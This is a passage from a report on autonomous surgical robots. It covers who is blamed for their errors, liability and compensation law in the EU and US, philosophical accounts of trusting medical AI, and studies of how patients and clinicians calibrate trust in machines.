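| A complication occurred in a cancer operation that the robot had invented | Made all the main decisions | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

In the cancer case, a third of respondents blamed the surgeon for a complication that the robot had failed to manage. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even when the surgeons had no role in the decision. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the surgeon in the cancer case had referred the patient for the procedure, and the surgeon in the hip case had recommended the operation and supervised it. Respondents came through social media and a website that paid them a dollar each, so they may not represent the wider public.

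The survey suggests that people find it hard to accept a harm with nobody to blame. Only 308 of nearly 11,000 answers, or about 3 per cent, were comments that no party was responsible, although respondents had to write this in. A hospital that keeps a supervisor in name only can therefore expect many people to blame that person.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has the same fear. In an October 2026 paper on liability, it warned that doctors could take the blame even if they could not override an AI system or adequately oversee it, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). In a separate framework that month, the AMA recommended assigning accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

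Before a hospital makes a surgeon responsible for a robot, it should check that she can see what the robot is about to do, recognise a mistake and stop it in time. A surgeon watching six operating rooms on a screen would fail this check. Jones and Bramstedt want the surgeon to keep ultimate accountability for the operation, which is reasonable only if she can do all three.

### Who should compensate the patient?

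Injured patients usually need money for further treatment, whether or not anyone deserves blame. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) compares three parties who might pay.

When a program only gives advice, the clinician is usually the one held liable, since she made the final decision. But the threat of a lawsuit can distort that decision. Muyskens and colleagues cite research by Tobia and colleagues that found doctors reduce their risk of liability by accepting a program's advice to give standard care, but get no comparable protection by rejecting its advice to do something unusual. Making the clinician pay for harm caused by a fully autonomous robot is hard to justify, because she didn't make the decision that caused it.

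The manufacturer has more control over the robot and is in the best position to fix it. Under product liability law, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. But an injury doesn't prove a defect. Even a robot that is safer than surgeons will injure some patients while working as intended, and those patients may get nothing. Iong adds that if the robot keeps learning after its sale, the company may argue that the fault developed later. American manufacturers also benefit from the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which limits claims against a company that has adequately warned the doctor about a product's risks. That defence should be weaker when the robot treats patients without a doctor.

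The hospital chose the robot and decides which patients it treats. Hospitals are already liable for the negligence of their staff, and a court could treat a robot similarly. This would give the patient one solvent organisation to claim against and give the hospital a reason to check the robot carefully. Liability might also discourage hospitals from using a robot that is safer than their surgeons, unless they can recover the money from the manufacturer when it is at fault.

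Insurance would spread the cost of compensating injured patients. If the robot injures 30 patients in 10,000 and each needs $200,000, compensation costs $600 per operation. If surgeons injure 50 in 10,000, it costs $1,000. A safer robot should therefore be cheaper to insure, though the insurer would need large reserves in case a software fault injured many people in the same week.

A no-fault scheme compensates patients without requiring them to prove negligence or a defect. New Zealand already covers many treatment injuries this way. Such a scheme suits autonomous robots because it compensates patients whom a good robot harms through bad luck. But it also reduces the pressure to prevent injuries, so hospitals and manufacturers should pay into the scheme according to their safety records, and someone still has to investigate what went wrong.

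A more radical idea is to make the robot a legal person that can be sued and carry its own insurance. No jurisdiction has done this, according to Iong, and it could let the robot's makers and users escape responsibility. Humans or their companies would still have to provide the money. Iong prefers to keep clinicians responsible when AI assists them and to shift liability towards organisations as the machine becomes more autonomous.

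Whichever rule applies, the parties should settle the details before the first operation. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms exporters use to establish who bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. A contract could, for example, make the hospital responsible for positioning the patient and maintaining the cameras, and the manufacturer responsible for what the robot does with a clear image.

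### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they should also be aware of automation bias. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so for some systems it might be enough for a person to monitor the system or handle the cases it escalates.

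These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Liability law is changing sooner, as EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026 that explicitly counts software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. A company can also be liable for faults caused by later updates under its control, which weakens the argument that the robot was fine when it left the factory. The directive still requires a defect, so it doesn't guarantee compensation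 to everyone a robot injures. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to show how an AI system had caused harm.

The United States has proposals but no settled national rule. The PATIENT AI Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy released as a draft on 29 October 2026, would have officials hold a public meeting on how to divide liability between doctors, hospitals, insurers and developers, as Mintz reports. It would not divide the liability itself. Other proposals go further:

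- A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would make developers liable for harm from their AI, in some cases without proof of carelessness. An organisation that substantially modified a system would count as its developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), so a hospital that retrained a robot could take on the manufacturer's liability.
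- The AI LEAD Act, which has sponsors from both parties in the Senate, would apply product liability to AI, as McCarty (2026) reports in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*.
- A draft from a House Democrat would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy calling for laws that shield doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that make vendors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Making vendors pay for defects seems right. The shield would let a doctor reject bad advice without fear of a lawsuit, but it would also protect her when she rejected good advice. If the program is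 better than she is, the shield could lead her to overrule more correct decisions.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 would require a human decision maker for critical clinical decisions. In May 2026 it was waiting for a vote in the state's House, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI*. Its sponsor, an emergency doctor, says that a partnership between a human and AI produces the best outcomes. That is often true when the human is better than the AI, but when the AI is better, most of the experimental evidence suggests that it does better alone. Requiring a doctor's approval for every decision could therefore lead to injuries in patients whom the robot would have treated safely. A law could instead require a named organisation to take responsibility for each robot, compensate anyone the robot harms, and show that any human review it uses reduces errors.

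## What it means to trust a robot

Even if a hospital names an organisation that will answer for a robot's mistakes, that does not settle whether a patient should trust the robot. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "trust", but part of it affects what a patient should check before a robot operates on her and whom she can reproach if it injures her. Most of the debate concerns software that diagnoses illness or chooses treatments, but the main arguments also apply to surgical robots.

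### Betrayal and disappointment

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust involves more than this, because it "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock hasn't betrayed her.

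People can also rely on other people without trusting them. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2020) imagines a burglar called Stan who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and plans his burglary around her habit. If she stays home one Monday, Stan can hardly accuse her of betrayal. Hatherley also imagines Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness and sees the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. If the doctor stopped caring whether he suffered, Brendan could reasonably feel betrayed.

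Philosophers have several accounts of what Brendan expects from his doctor that Stan does not expect from the homeowner:

- **Goodwill.** Baier's answer is that Brendan relies on his doctor's goodwill towards him. A patient whose surgeon is careful only because she fears a lawsuit relies on the surgeon's fear, which isn't trust.
- **Responsiveness.** Karen Jones adds that the person who trusts expects the other to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her.
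- **Shared interests.** For Russell Hardin, Brendan must believe that his doctor takes his interests into account because they are his.
- **Commitment.** Katherine Hawley drops motives altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who lives on the leftovers may go hungry one day, but nobody has betrayed him, because nobody undertook to feed him. A surgeon who agrees to operate has made a commitment, so a patient can trust her even if she is thinking mainly about lawsuits.

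Trust also means leaving the other person some freedom. Someone who watches a colleague constantly and constrains what he does may rely on him but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not trust him.

### Hatherley's argument against trusting medical AI

Hatherley applies these accounts to AI and draws a conclusion about doctors. His argument has six steps:

1. Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. They must have suitable motives, or an obligation to do what one trusts them to do.
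2. A medical AI system has no motives. It can't have obligations either, because it makes no sense to blame it when it fails.
3. Patients can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.
4. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have to defer to it. They will lose their epistemic authority, which is their standing as the people whose judgement settles what is wrong and what will help.
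5. Patients will then depend on AI for things they used to depend on doctors for.
6. Since patients can't trust AI, the trust in their relationships with doctors may become shallower.

The second step is plausible for present systems. Hardin wrote that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton even if someone had programmed it to discover and serve his interests. A chatbot can produce the words "I care about you" for a patient, but a program trained on human conversation would do so whether or not it cared. Hatherley points out that if an AI misses a fatal illness, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital.

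The fourth step rests on the duty to defer that Bjerring and Busch defend, and the inference from the fourth step to the sixth is the weakest part of the argument. Brendan trusts his doctor to tell him the truth, to notice that he is frightened and to keep trying when a treatment fails. None of this requires her to be the best available judge of a scan. Hatherley accepts that a tool such as a stethoscope has little effect on trust, because the doctor interprets what she hears through it.

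His argument applies better to full autonomy, where no doctor interprets anything. It also applies to a doctor who passes on a program's conclusion without being able to assess it. *Trust Over Time*, a 2026 conference abstract, warns that as systems become more autonomous, trust may shift from reasoning that doctor and patient share to an opaque "mediated reliance".

A loss of trust would do practical harm. Hatherley cites evidence that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to their treatment. But some distrust is healthy, and Michiel De Proost recounts how it helped end the era when doctors were assumed to always know best. A patient who distrusts a robot enough to ask how often it injures people is arguably better off than one who trusts a human surgeon too much to ask the same question.

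### Does it matter that a robot has no goodwill?

Jakob Thrane Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, answers Hatherley with a blunt "so what?" He argues that patients care mostly about whether a system is accurate and consistent, and that criticising it for being untrustworthy is like criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back.

For a patient deciding who should operate, Mainz is largely right. A surgeon who cares may take more trouble over an awkward case, but if that prevents injuries, it has already lowered the surgeon's injury rate. A robot that injures fewer people than caring surgeons do is therefore safer despite having no goodwill, and treating the surgeon's goodwill as a further safety advantage counts it twice.

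A doctor's goodwill can still help with whatever the comparison left out, such as signs of glaucoma that an eye doctor might notice while checking for diabetic damage. A surgeon may also make an extra effort in an emergency too rare to have come up in any test. Mainz's reply is therefore stronger when the evidence about the robot covers more outcomes and more kinds of patient.

Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations. In his example, a patient, Smith, will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith and his doctor, Jones, are Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith refuses the blood and trusts Jones not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion was possible. Jones says nothing and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones had a moral obligation to stay silent.

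This example does little to weaken Hatherley's argument. Jones might have had an obligation that a more important one overrode. And even if trust creates no obligations, a surgeon has duties to her patient because she agreed to treat him, while a robot has none.

### Accounts of trust that include machines

In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reject the assumption that only humans can be trusted. For them, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. They describe a doctor who uses a system many times until she knows how well it performs and what errors it tends to make. She trusts the system when she then relies on it without checking it further.

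This describes a real change in the doctor's behaviour, but it leaves out what Baier was trying to explain. Stan might stop watching the house once he is sure of the homeowner's routine, and on this account he would then trust her. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that human trust is a richer variety of the same thing. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, similarly separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI.

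The account is also hard to apply to patients. A doctor may use a program hundreds of times, but a patient has her gallbladder removed only once and is unconscious while the robot does it. She can't monitor the robot whether or not she trusts it, so not monitoring it doesn't show that she trusts it. The account doesn't establish when a doctor should stop checking, either. A doctor who stops because the program has been reliable may miss a fault introduced by a later update.

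In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems manifest "technically mediated intentions", roughly the aims that people build into them, and propose analysing trust in terms of reliability, competence and intentions. For example, an engineer who requires a surgical robot to reach a high level of confidence before it cuts has built some concern for patients into the machine. If the company later lowers that level so that hospitals can fit in more operations, it has built in a different priority.

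In both cases, though, the intentions belong to people, and a patient harmed by the looser limit would have a complaint against the company. Good intentions also don't reliably predict what a learning system will do. SRT-H learned by imitating experts, and a robot trained this way could pick up habits that nobody meant to teach it.

Some philosophers tie trust to discretion, the authority to settle a question that no rule settles in advance. In this sense, a doctor trusts a program when she lets it settle such a question because she expects it to do well and because doing well is its purpose. The second reason is about what ought to happen, so she has a legitimate grievance if the program fails. She can hold the failure against the people who built the program and invited her to use it, even if she has never met them, but not against the program itself. People trust couriers they have never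 seen in much the same way.

This account suits fully autonomous robots best, because delegating a decision to a robot gives it discretion. Unlike Ferrario's definition, it doesn't count Stan as trusting the homeowner, because he gives her no authority and has no right to expect her to leave at nine. It also allows a patient to trust a robot to decide how to cut without trusting it to decide whether she needs the operation. But the account depends on the makers accepting an obligation to meet the patient's expectations, which they haven't done if the sales contract disclaims all responsibility for what the robot does.

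### When to believe an output that no one can check

Whichever account of trust is right, a patient needs grounds for believing that the robot will perform well. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses this problem for computer simulations. A simulation is "epistemically opaque" when it runs through more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a simulation's result, they could believe very few results.

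Durán and Formanek adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. The two cups may taste the same, so one needs other evidence about the machine. For simulations, Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence:

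- **Verification and validation:** checking that the software correctly implements its mathematical model, and that the results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- **Track record:** the history of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

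They add that each source must itself be reliable, but admit they can't say where this chain of checking ends. In practice a hospital has to stop somewhere, for example with an outside laboratory whose methods other laboratories have tested.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and explains why a high score does not by itself justify believing a model's output. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.95. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance level. The two original sets of photographs evidently did differ in some real way, but Durán denies that this justified anyone in judging from a person's face that he was a criminal.

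A medical program could have a similar flaw. If a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, a program might learn to associate that scanner's images with pneumonia. It would score well until the hospital started using the scanner for everyone. Durán therefore treats reliability as a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and the track record as only partial evidence of it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the same idea to medical AI and ties reliability to the particular task, so a robot might be reliable for planned gallbladder operations but unreliable for emergencies.

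How confident a committee should be in a robot after a run of safe operations depends on the other evidence it has. Suppose a robot injures either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent of patients, and has completed 300 operations without an injury. The chance of such a run is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, at the lower rate and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, at the higher rate, so the record is about 15 times as likely if the robot is the safer kind. A committee that had found the engineering sound, and thought the two rates equally likely, should now be about 94 per cent confident that the robot is the safer kind. A committee that had found careless testing, and gave the robot only a 10 per cent chance of being the safer kind, should be about 63 per cent confident after seeing the same record.

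Reliabilism has more trouble when a doctor and a machine disagree about a particular patient. The obvious rule is to believe whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory is currently insufficient to settle such disagreements. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the program is right 98 per cent of the time, the doctor is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 6.8 per cent of cases:

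- program right, doctor wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9 per cent
- doctor right, program wrong: 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 per cent

The program is right in 72 per cent of the disagreements, so believing it is generally the better choice. But it is wrong in 28 per cent of them, far above its usual error rate of 2 per cent. A doctor with a specific reason for her doubts, such as knowing that the patient has an implant that confuses the program, could well be right to overrule it.

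### Trusting the maker, the hospital and the regulator

Patients seldom see any of this evidence, so they depend on organisations that do. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that asking people to trust medical AI means asking them to trust the technology companies behind it, which have given them little reason to. Trust would leave patients dependent on a company's goodwill. The paper calls on governments to make companies reliable first, through enforceable rules and penalties that make it in their own interest to behave well. Trust might then develop if the companies earn it.

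Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, an English scheme from 2013 to reuse family doctors' records for research and other purposes. People objected to the loss of privacy and to commercial companies' involvement, and the government eventually withdrew the scheme. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about losing public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues think the people in charge failed to take the objections seriously, and better publicity would not have fixed this. They have similar doubts about voluntary codes of ethics, which reassure only those who already trust the company that signs them.

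Putting enforcement first seems sensible, since a patient can't examine a company's motives but can find out whether it has to pay for the harm it causes. She then has to depend on the regulator, though, because penalties deter companies only if somebody detects the faults. In *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery*, a paper about the surgeon-controlled da Vinci, John Sullins warned that surgeons can't simply leave the judgement to regulators, because new surgical techniques and devices sometimes reach patients without a clinical trial. The count by Lee and colleagues supports his warning, since most of the surgical robots the FDA cleared came without clinical test data. Participants in a British study, *Cautious optimism*, mostly trusted regulators, though often on conditions such as constant review.

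The robot, its maker, the hospital and the regulator can each fail a patient in a different way:

| | What the patient depends on it for | How it could fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Performing as well as it did in its tests | It has a rare fault that no test revealed |
| Maker | Testing updates and reporting faults | It learns of a fault and keeps quiet |
| Hospital | Choosing suitable patients and maintaining the equipment | It uses the robot on patients who would be safer with a surgeon |
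| Regulator | Demanding good evidence and withdrawing unsafe machines | It clears the robot on weak evidence |

On the accounts of trust that Hatherley uses, a patient can rely on the robot but not trust it. Hawley's account easily explains how a patient could trust companies, hospitals and public bodies, because they make commitments and sometimes break them. It is less clear that an organisation can have goodwill, although the people who work for it can. Hatherley deliberately leaves institutional trust aside, so his argument doesn't rule out trust in a hospital replacing some of the trust patients now place in individual doctors.

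Patients' trust in hospital staff can extend too far to the software the staff use. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' confidence in a diagnostic program seemed to grow out of good experiences with hospital staff. One man mentioned his hernia operation, his new knee joint and his shoulder. This is partly reasonable, because the staff who treated him well may also choose their software well. But a successful knee replacement is very weak evidence that a program reads biopsies accurately.

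### One patient's choice

A hypothetical patient needs her gallbladder removed. The available robot injures the bile duct in 0.1 per cent of patients like her, and the best available surgeon in 0.3 per cent. She and her doctor have already agreed on the operation and on what the robot should do if the surgery turns out to be difficult.

None of the accounts gives her a decisive reason to refuse. Hatherley would say she relies on the robot, while Ferrario and colleagues would say she trusts it, provided she is content to let it work without close checking. The difference here is only in wording, since she would face the same risk and book the same operation either way, and Mainz would tell her not to worry about which description to use.

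Other differences would affect what she does. If she follows Durán and Formanek, she will want to know that someone independent has checked how the robot works and whether its software has changed since the tests, because the 0.1 per cent may be an older version's record. If she agrees with Kerasidou and colleagues, she will ask who can force the manufacturer to fix a fault, and she might hesitate to use even an excellent robot in a country where nobody can. Starke's account gives her a reason to ask who set the robot's safety limits and what they were trying to achieve. If she thinks of trust as granting discretion, she will want a clear list of the decisions she is handing over.

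A patient who merely relies on a robot, rather than trusting it, loses less than talk of betrayal suggests. If the robot injures her even though everyone involved did their work properly, nobody has betrayed her, but a careful surgeon who injured her through bad luck wouldn't have betrayed her either. She could still feel betrayed by the manufacturer if it had hidden a known fault.

She does lose someone who has a duty to think about her while she is unconscious. Sullins mentions a real dilemma for surgeons, who may open a patient up for one condition and find a dangerous tumour that she never agreed to have removed. A good surgeon would consider what this particular woman would want. A robot could follow the rule she agreed with her doctor, but the rule covers only what the two of them foresaw. The hospital could have the robot stop and call a surgeon who has met her. She would then be relying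 on the robot to remove her gallbladder and trusting the surgeon to decide about the tumour.

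## Measuring whether people trust the robot as much as it deserves

Even a good robot can lead to avoidable injuries if people misjudge it. Patients who trust it too little will choose a human surgeon who is more likely to injure them, and staff who trust it too much will fail to catch its mistakes. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, offer them hypothetical choices, or watch whether they follow its advice. Most of their evidence concerns software that diagnoses illness, because no patient has yet encountered an autonomous surgical robot.

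### Questionnaires, choices and behaviour

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements about a system, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, including "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all 12.

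The questionnaire takes minutes and suits almost any machine, but it measures only attitudes. A surgeon who has worked with a bad robot for years could truthfully give it a 7 for familiarity, even if she doesn't trust it. A 6 for dependability could mean that she expects one failure in a hundred operations or one in ten thousand, so nobody can compare her score with the robot's real failure rate.

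Asan and Choudhury (2021), in *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, reviewed 48 studies and found that about 26 used surveys or interviews. In one of these, 102 caregivers completed a trust checklist about robots in elder care. Those who trusted robots more were more eager to work with them, but a survey can't show whether they would notice when a robot was wrong.

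In a choice experiment, people repeatedly pick between two options that differ in several ways, such as accuracy and whether a doctor is present. Researchers then use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Choosing forces people to make trade-offs, whereas on a questionnaire they can rate everything as very important. But the choices are usually hypothetical, and a preference may rest on a mistaken belief about which option is safer.

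Behaviour is the most direct evidence of trust, since a robot's mistakes take effect only if people act on them. But it doesn't reveal people's reasons. A nurse with no time to check a program may follow it even though she distrusts it. A surgical patient's only observable behaviour is whether she accepts the operation.

### The two rates of calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, case by case. For someone who reviews a machine's decisions, two rates measure it:

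- a, the share of correct outputs that she follows
- b, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects

Suppose a program makes 100 decisions, 90 of them correct, and two doctors, Anna and Ben, each review all 100. For simplicity, assume that rejecting a wrong decision leads to the right one and rejecting a correct decision leads to a wrong one.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire, out of 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
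| Outputs followed | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs followed (a) | 88 of 90, or 98% | 81 of 90, or 90% |
| Wrong outputs rejected (b) | 8 of 10, or 80% | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Right decisions in the end | 96 | 82 |

Ben follows 90 per cent of the outputs of a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, so his trust looks perfectly calibrated overall, but he would expect the same result if he rejected one output in ten at random. Anyone who follows a share q of outputs at random will, on average, follow q of the correct ones (a) and reject 1 − q of the wrong ones (b), so a + b = 1. Ben's rates add up to 1 and Anna's to 1.78, so only Anna can tell good outputs from bad.

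A doctor who followed every output would also have rates that add up to 1, but she would make 90 right decisions to Ben's 82. The sum measures how well someone tells good outputs from bad, not how many decisions she gets right.

The radiologists' two rates in the earlier experiment on automation bias add up to roughly 1.0 to 1.25, so the least successful group did little better than chance at telling which suggestions to follow.

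Measuring b requires many wrong outputs. Anna rejected eight out of ten wrong outputs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her rejection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Narrowing it to roughly 10 points either side of 80 would take about 60 wrong outputs, and a program that errs once in 200 decisions would have to make some 12,000 decisions to produce that many. A hospital can plant errors in a simulation instead, although staff who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual.

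People can rate a machine's advice as trustworthy even when it is wrong. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI's advice was incorrect. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* cautions that the result might differ if the doctors were clearly trying to give their best answers. This caveat weakens the comparison with doctors, but it doesn't explain why people trusted incorrect advice.

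Trust also depends on what the AI advises. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they didn't need medical care. This may be partly sensible, since believing a mistaken "you're fine" may leave a serious illness untreated, which is worse than wasting an appointment by ignoring a correct one.

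### Why people turn down a machine as accurate as a doctor

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. The sign-up rate was 40 per cent when a human would make the diagnosis, but only 26 per cent when a computer of comparable accuracy would. The students were choosing a real service, so the result is evidence of behaviour as well as opinion.

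Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a fear they call "uniqueness neglect". People think of their own bodies and circumstances as unusual and expect a machine to treat them like an average patient. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants chose for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

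The fear is sometimes justified. In the earlier example, the robot was safer on average but doubled the risk for patients with scarring from previous surgery. But feeling unusual is weak evidence of being medically unusual, and a program may use more details from a patient's record than a doctor has time to read. A worried patient would do better to ask how the robot performs on people with her condition and medical history.

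In three of Longoni's other experiments, participants learned how well each provider performed and rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that the average rating was above 4 whenever the AI performed better.

| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
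|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

The pacemaker experiment is especially relevant because it concerned surgery and gave participants complication rates. People preferred the safer machine, though less strongly than they preferred the safer of two humans.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that people weigh their dislike of it against accuracy and price. In one of their experiments, people chose between providers with accuracies of 81 to 87 per cent and prices of $20 to $60. Being automated lowered a provider's appeal by 29.78 points on average, but the effect varied widely between participants, with a standard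 deviation of 52.23. If individual preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have favoured the machine at equal accuracy and price.

Later accounts omit this qualification. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) cites Longoni's research as showing that most people preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. The averages show the opposite. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) had warned in a rejoinder to Longoni that playing down the role of accuracy would lead to such mistakes.

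In an experiment with 634 Americans, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared care by AI alone, care by a doctor using AI and an ordinary visit. Concerns about trust, privacy and communication differed between the scenarios, but the perceived risk of poor performance did not differ significantly. A low trust score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects the machine to make more mistakes.

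### How seeing a mistake changes people's confidence

People can also lose confidence in a better machine after watching it work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. The tasks were to predict how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. Participants then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. In four of the experiments, the human forecasts were their own.

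The model was more accurate than people in every experiment, with human forecasts having 15 to 29 per cent more error for the students and 90 to 97 per cent more for the passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the human's, 610 saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

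In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People who expected near-perfect forecasts may have been right to lose some confidence in the model when it fell short, but switching to a worse forecaster was a mistake. Similarly, a patient who hears that a robot has injured someone should ask how often surgeons injure people.

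*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to find the opposite. In six experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human before they saw any results. Patients might therefore be quite willing to use a new robot until the first publicised injury it causes.

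Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. They made this comparison across separate experiments, so it is tentative. If it holds, surgeons may be harder to persuade than patients, because the robot would replace their own judgement.

### What patients and clinicians think of autonomous care

In the largest recent choice experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 American adults chose between imaginary visits in which an AI analysed a photograph of their skin to diagnose a rash. Each person compared six pairs of visits. The table gives the average change in the probability of choosing a visit.

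| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
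| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that accuracy outweighed every other feature. That is true across the full range of accuracy, but no sensible hospital would offer an AI worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from general practitioner level to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present. If the effects add up, people would prefer an AI at general practitioner level with a clinician present (37.5 points) to a better-than-specialist AI without one (32.5). This is an inference, because Bracic and colleagues estimated average effects, not the appeal of particular combinations.

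Respondents may have assumed that the clinician would make the diagnosis more accurate, but earlier experiments suggest that this is often wrong when the AI is better than the person checking it. All the visits used AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred a doctor without it.

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,221 American adults. Respondents liked fully autonomous surgery less than surgery in which a robot guided the surgeon or copied the surgeon's movements. People in poorer health were warier of autonomous surgery, although they may be more likely to need an operation. The survey defined an autonomous robot as one that works without direct interaction with the surgeon. The definition didn't include injury rates, so respondents may have been rejecting a robot they imagined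 to be dangerous.

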